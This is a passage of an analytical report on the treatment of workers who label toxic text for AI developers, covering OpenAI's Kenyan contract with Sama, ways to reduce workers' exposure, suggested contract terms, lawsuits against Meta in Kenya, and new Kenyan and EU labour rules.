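The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that people exploit others only if they gain unfairly and believe, or have good reason to believe, that their gains wrong someone. If OpenAI believed that the labellers had individual counselling and could refuse tasks, it didn't knowingly take advantage of workers who lacked these protections. It could still be at fault for failing to check. OpenAI belongs to the Partnership on AI, a coalition that has warned about precarious conditions for data workers. TIME doesn't date the warning, so it may have come after the contracts.

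OpenAI's responsibility for the content is harder to shift to Sama, because OpenAI knew what kinds of text it was sending, even if it knew nothing about Sama's wages. A client that sends descriptions of child abuse has good reason to ask how the contractor will protect the people who read them.

### Complaints and benefits across the industry

The complaints about Sama resemble others in the industry. DW's *Africa's content moderators want compensation for job trauma* reports claims of inadequate psychological support at Majorel, another outsourcing company. Majorel's owner reportedly denies the claims. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* describes the allegations of 30 former workers on Meta's outsourced operations, based on court records, internal emails and confidentiality agreements. Such agreements could make the work harder to bear, since Gauthier and colleagues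 found that moderators who discussed their jobs with fewer people tended to be more depressed. *When Testing AI Tests Us* extends the concern to red-teamers, who provoke AI models into producing harmful content and document it.

Some researchers describe the conditions as exploitative. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports that four workshop participants described labelling for content moderation this way. They relied partly on TIME's investigation of the OpenAI project, so their judgement is not independent evidence about that project. The AI ethicist Andrew Strait, quoted by TIME, said more broadly that generative models depend on "massive supply chains of human labor".

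If poor pay and working conditions are widespread in the labelling industry, blaming one contractor may miss part of the cause. Some philosophers call exploitation structural when the rules of a market unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. A contractor that raised wages and cut workloads might lose its clients to a cheaper rival, so even well-meaning managers would have a reason to keep conditions poor. Clients with large budgets have more freedom to pay for better conditions.

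Others stress the jobs that labelling provides. Defenders of low-wage factories argue that they bring work and investment to poor countries and contribute to growth, and a similar argument applies to data labelling where unemployment is high. Sama's count of 50,000 people it has helped is weak support for this argument, because it doesn't show how they would have fared without the company. Spence and DeMarco's survey of another company offers better evidence that moderation need not be a bad job. Half of the moderators who had moved there from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved, perhaps because the company had designed a support service specifically for them.

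## Getting toxic text labelled with less harm to workers

Developers can reduce the harm of labelling toxic text by having people read less of it and by improving the terms of work for those who still do.

### What a person still has to read

OpenAI's 2022 detector needed tens of thousands of passages labelled by people. A general language model can now label text from a written policy, without toxic training examples of its own. How well this works depends on the text. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Gemini 3.5's F-1 score fell from 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful to 0.60 on random ones, and Yue and Vance found that models flagged too many comments containing "you". A model can therefore read most of the text, but people have to check its labels.

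Checking takes far less exposure than labelling everything. Suppose a developer wants labels for 100,000 random posts, of which 2.7 per cent are unsafe, as in the Bluesky sample. People who labelled them all would read 2,700 unsafe posts. With Gemini's error rates, the model would flag about 3,300 posts, of which 1,800 would be unsafe, and miss another 900. To estimate what share *p* of the flags are correct, within a margin *e* and with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers need a random sample of about

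*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

If 55 per cent of flagged posts are unsafe, reviewers need to read 380 of them to estimate that share to within five points, and about 210 of those will be unsafe. Reviewers also need to read a sample of the unflagged posts to find out how much the model missed. Fewer than 1 per cent of those are unsafe, so reading 2,000 of them would cost money but do little harm, as it would add fewer than 20 unsafe posts.

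The saving shrinks quickly if the developer wants equally reliable figures for every category and language. Eight categories in three languages would require a sample of more than 9,000 flagged posts, nearly three times as many as the model flagged. Sampling also only measures errors, so if there are too many, someone has to rewrite the policy and rerun the model, or correct the labels by hand.

People still have to make some of the judgements. Majumdar and colleagues had to label 4,000 posts themselves because a model's accuracy can't be measured without reference labels. People are also needed for edge cases, such as the erotica with ambiguous consent that one of Sama's workers asked OpenAI about, and for languages in which detectors have had little training data, where a model may miss an insult that any speaker would recognise. The people who write the policy could label the first few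 hundred passages themselves, which would show them the gaps in their rules and what they were asking others to read.

Synthetic toxic text corrected particular faults in OpenAI's detector but could not replace labelled customer text. Someone also still has to check the generated text, as ToxiGen's unreliable labels show.

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer then uses the new answer as a demonstration. A model can also judge which of two answers is less harmful. This spares people from writing safe answers or ranking dangerous ones. It doesn't produce the category labels that OpenAI bought in Kenya, although a model given a written policy can attempt those too.

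### Pay, exposure and the right to refuse

The best-known standard for buying this kind of work is the Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022), in which "data enrichment" means labelling and similar tasks. It asks developers to pay more than the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, test the instructions, and give workers a way to ask questions and contest rejected work. If pay is by the task, the rate should be

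hourly living wage / tasks that a worker can complete in an hour.

The pilot should measure how many passages people finish an hour, counting the time spent reading instructions, training and checking work. If they finish ten an hour and the living wage is $3 an hour, each passage should pay 30 cents. The developer should keep timing the work and adjust the rate.

Paying workers by the hour to label toxic text is safer than paying them per item. A labeller paid per item loses money by pausing after reading a description of child abuse, and Sama's commission for speed created the same problem.

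The guidelines set no limit on exposure. The Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) comes closer by listing questions for a buyer to ask an outsourcing company. The questions cover mental health support, whether workers can move to another project, whether they can decline a sudden change in hours without repercussions, and how many quit or lost their jobs in the past year. But the guidance doesn't specify which answers are acceptable, so the buyer has to set the thresholds.

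There is little evidence for any particular daily limit on exposure. The surveys of moderators linked distress to seeing disturbing material every day, but not clearly to hours per day, and they can't establish cause. They give slightly more support to rotating workers onto other tasks for whole days than to shortening their daily exposure, but rotation exposes more people to the material.

Softening toxic text before workers read it has had disappointing results so far. In a simulated moderation task with 80 people, *HateBuffer* tested software that paraphrases insults and hides their targets. People who used the software felt no better and no less tired than those who didn't, though they were no less accurate.

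Workers are more likely to attend counselling if it is scheduled into their paid shifts, as it was at TaskUs, where most moderators attended. Sama's workers said that pressure to be productive kept them from going. A contract should therefore provide for individual sessions and exclude that time from any productivity target.

A right to refuse toxic material does little for workers who lose pay when they use it. An agent on Sama's OpenAI project who moved to harmless work lost the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, which was 29 per cent of the $240 that an agent without commission earned. The buyer could instead build that amount into the wage and guarantee it for a period after a worker moves. This would make the project slightly more expensive, but it would remove the financial reason to stay on work that is making someone ill.

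Workers need to know what a job involves before they can refuse it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one of the Kenyan lawsuits against Meta alleges that Sama's job advertisements were misleading and gave no warning about the nature of moderation. Sama has called the allegations inaccurate. An employer can avoid such a dispute by describing the categories of toxic text in the advertisement, showing applicants a few mild examples and then worse ones, and letting them withdraw.

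Outside assessment can push companies towards some of these terms. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, gave the labelling company Appen 4 out of 10. Appen made 15 changes after dealing with the assessors, including more therapy support, a wellness programme for moderators and a standard process for seeking workers' consent to the risks. These changes improve Appen's policies, but a buyer can't tell from them whether its moderators became any healthier.

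### What to put in the contract

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's and Sama's accounts of the Kenyan project because nobody published the records needed to do so. The table lists suggested contract terms and the records an auditor would need.

| Subject | Term | Records to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A local living wage, with no commission for speed | Payslips and the pilot's timings |
| Exposure | A daily limit, and regular days on other work | Passages read, by worker and category |
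| Refusal | A move to other work at the same pay | Requests to move, and pay before and after |
| Counselling | Individual sessions in paid time | Sessions offered and attended, without names |
| Disclosure | A description and examples before hiring | Job advertisements and dated consent forms |
| Subcontractors | The same terms at every level, and a right to inspect | Subcontracts, and private interviews with workers |

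The Partnership on AI's vendor guidance also tells buyers to settle who will pay for such measures and what the penalty is if the contractor ignores them. A buyer who demands counselling without paying more gives the contractor a reason to skimp on it. Better pay for labellers need not cost much. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which an agent took home about $1.33. Doubling the agent's take-home pay would have raised the bill by about 11 per cent before tax, or $16,000 on a $150,000 contract.

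Workers should be able to get care after their contracts end, because symptoms can persist. The contractor may close while they still need treatment, as Sama's liquidation shows, so the company buying the labels could pay for later treatment through a separate fund. Workers' ordinary medical benefits may fall well short of what they need. In The Standard's *Kenyans working for Facebook paid far less than others, court told*, the moderators' side puts their medical cover at around 50,000 shillings, a few hundred dollars.

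The buyer's own staff also need auditing. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024) includes questions for each development team about how it calculated pay, whether it counted the time spent on training and instructions, and whether it paid for all completed work. The template and the vendor guidance are now available in final versions, according to the organisation's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*. The organisation also reports, in *AI is powered by data enrichment workers…*, that DeepMind tested its sourcing guidelines and adopted them throughout the company. This suggests the guidelines are workable for a large developer, but the report comes from the organisation that wrote them with DeepMind.

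### The Kenyan cases against Meta

All these measures are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. The main legal test of a client's responsibility for outsourced workers is under way in Kenya, in cases about moderating Facebook. Those cases do not concern the passages Sama's workers labelled for OpenAI.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions and alleged violations of moderators' rights. In March 2023, other moderators, whose number grew to about 185, sued Meta, Sama and Majorel over mass redundancies. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, they also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire people who had worked for Sama.

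Meta asked the labour court to remove it from both cases, arguing that it was a foreign company with no business in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. The court refused, and on 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), published by Kenya Law, the judges held that the claims against Meta could go ahead. They left two questions of fact for a full hearing, namely whether Meta employed the moderators and whether its online business operates in Kenya. They made no finding that anyone had mistreated the moderators. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims.

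At an early stage of the case, a Kenyan labour judge took the view that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked with Facebook's own software, and the court ordered psychiatric care for them. But NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that the Court of Appeal set aside orders about working conditions in a separate decision, probably including the order for care. Neither the early finding nor that order is a safe guide to what the law requires.

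Meta agreed to mediation with the second group in August 2023, but the mediation failed. Both cases were still ongoing when Nothias reviewed them in 2026, and in November Ngugi described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, cites a 2005 Kenyan decision for the rule that whoever assigns and supervises outsourced work is liable when it injures a worker. If the trial court applies that rule to psychological harm, it could also apply to a developer that sends passages to a contractor and directs how the contractor's staff label them.

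Two other cases are pending. One accuses Meta of amplifying hate speech during the war in Ethiopia. It concerns the victims of posts rather than moderators, but the High Court's reason for hearing it is relevant here. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that Kenya had jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the case began. Sama ran that centre, so hiring a contractor may itself give local courts jurisdiction over a foreign client. The High Court scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on whether to admit new evidence.

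The other lawsuit involves work closer to data labelling. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that the work in dispute included both moderation and training Meta's AI on recordings from its smart glasses. The claim comes to 120 million shillings per person.

### New rules in Kenya and the EU

A bill before Kenya's parliament could settle the question of liability differently. The government introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill two months after Meta lost its appeals. It would make an outsourcing company liable for any claims its staff bring under their employment contracts, and the company could not argue in its defence that someone else benefited from the work.

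Readers of the bill disagree about whom this helps. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents it as a stricter rule for employers, and quotes a lawyer concerned that it could deter outsourcing companies. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, argues in *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power* that workers could in future sue Sama but not Meta. The bill's wording on contractors doesn't expressly forbid a claim against the client, but a court could easily read it as making the contractor solely responsible. Workers who won a claim could then collect only from the contractor, which might have no money left.

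President William Ruto's account of the bill supports SOMO's suspicion about the bill's purpose, but not SOMO's reading of its text. In December 2024 he told Sama's representatives at a public meeting that the law had changed and that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". The bill had not become law, and its wording would make Sama easier to sue. Its sponsor, Aaron Cheruiyot, said on Kenyans.co.ke and X that it would attract investors while respecting Kenyan labour law. Meta has denied lobbying for it.

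Another clause could help labellers. Rotich (2026), in *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers*, reports that clause 10 would recognise remote staff of outsourcing companies as employees, even if they have no appointment letter or physical workplace. Union leaders want the clause to state that people hired online are employees, not independent contractors.

In June 2026, the High Court dismissed a petition by 36 digital workers who said the Senate had passed the bill without enough public participation. The judge ruled that nobody could challenge a bill before it became law. According to *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026), the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly in July and still needed the Assembly's approval and the president's assent.

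Kenyan courts have strengthened the position of people in insecure jobs. *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers* (Kamau, 2026) describes a ruling of 24 July that employers cannot use repeated short contracts to deny staff the rights of permanent employees. The case concerned a county government, but it may also matter to labelling companies that renew short contracts. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports another decision, which allows outsourced workers to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace.

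The EU's main supply-chain law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, requires very large companies to look for and address human rights abuses among their suppliers. Under changes agreed in December 2025, it will apply only from July 2029, and only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion, or to foreign companies with that turnover inside the EU. The changes also dropped a common EU rule on civil liability, so a labeller's ability to sue will depend on national law. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for platform workers to count as employees, but it covers work done in the EU, so it doesn't help someone labelling text in Nairobi.

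### Workers' own organisations

Labellers and moderators have also organised to get better terms. With support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya, the African Content Moderators Union grew out of the vote in May 2023 by people who had worked for contractors of Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI. In *Data Workers Organizing*, its co-founder Mathenge asks for living wages, fair recruitment, training, chances of promotion, industry-wide standards and performance-based incentives. For toxic text, the incentives would have to reward something other than speed, or they would bring back the pressure that workers at Sama described.

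The Data Labelers Association covers a wider range of work. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for an AI data company for eight hours a day, then work a second job posing as a sex chatbot. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), he said that he had developed insomnia and could no longer be intimate with his wife. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. A buyer could partly meet the last demand at almost no cost by limiting confidentiality to customers' data and letting workers discuss their conditions with doctors, relatives and unions.

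So far these groups have won more attention than enforceable terms. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* describes how the association's president and a moderators' representative campaigned together against the liability bill in August 2025. The Senate still passed it. Mathenge's 2024 account of the union lists demands but no agreements with employers. The ruling on outsourced workers' union rights gives both groups a better basis for bargaining, if the employer stays in Kenya.

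### Whether stricter terms drive the work away

That proviso is serious. SOMO cites an investigation which found that Meta's moderation work had moved to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, and Ruto said that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. Mutemi thinks other governments have concluded that holding Meta to account leads to job losses. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the move, but the government of a country with high youth unemployment has reason to worry about losing jobs.

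Companies also make such threats without carrying them out. Uber and Bolt warned that capping their commission from Kenyan drivers at 15 per cent would destroy tens of thousands of economic opportunities. Kenya set the cap at 18 per cent, and Uber stayed, although drivers say it still charges more than the cap. The comparison is limited, because taxis have to operate near their passengers, while English text can be sent anywhere for labelling. Swahili text is harder to move because the labellers have to speak Swahili.

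Wages alone give a client little reason to move work to another country. If agents' take-home pay is about a tenth of what the client pays, even halving it would save about 5 per cent. Lawsuits and bad publicity are probably stronger reasons, and a company can try to escape both by moving. A client that uses the same contract terms in every country removes much of the advantage of moving. Governments in the region could also reduce that advantage by agreeing on common minimum standards.

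Automation threatens the jobs more than relocation does, but it is also the most reliable way to reduce workers' exposure to toxic text. Sama's workers objected in 2022 when managers took away harmful work in the name of protecting them, and labellers will lose work in the same way if a developer replaces them with a model. The developer could reduce the loss by giving experienced labellers the work that remains, such as testing policies and checking the model's decisions in their own languages, with pay that reflects their expertise.
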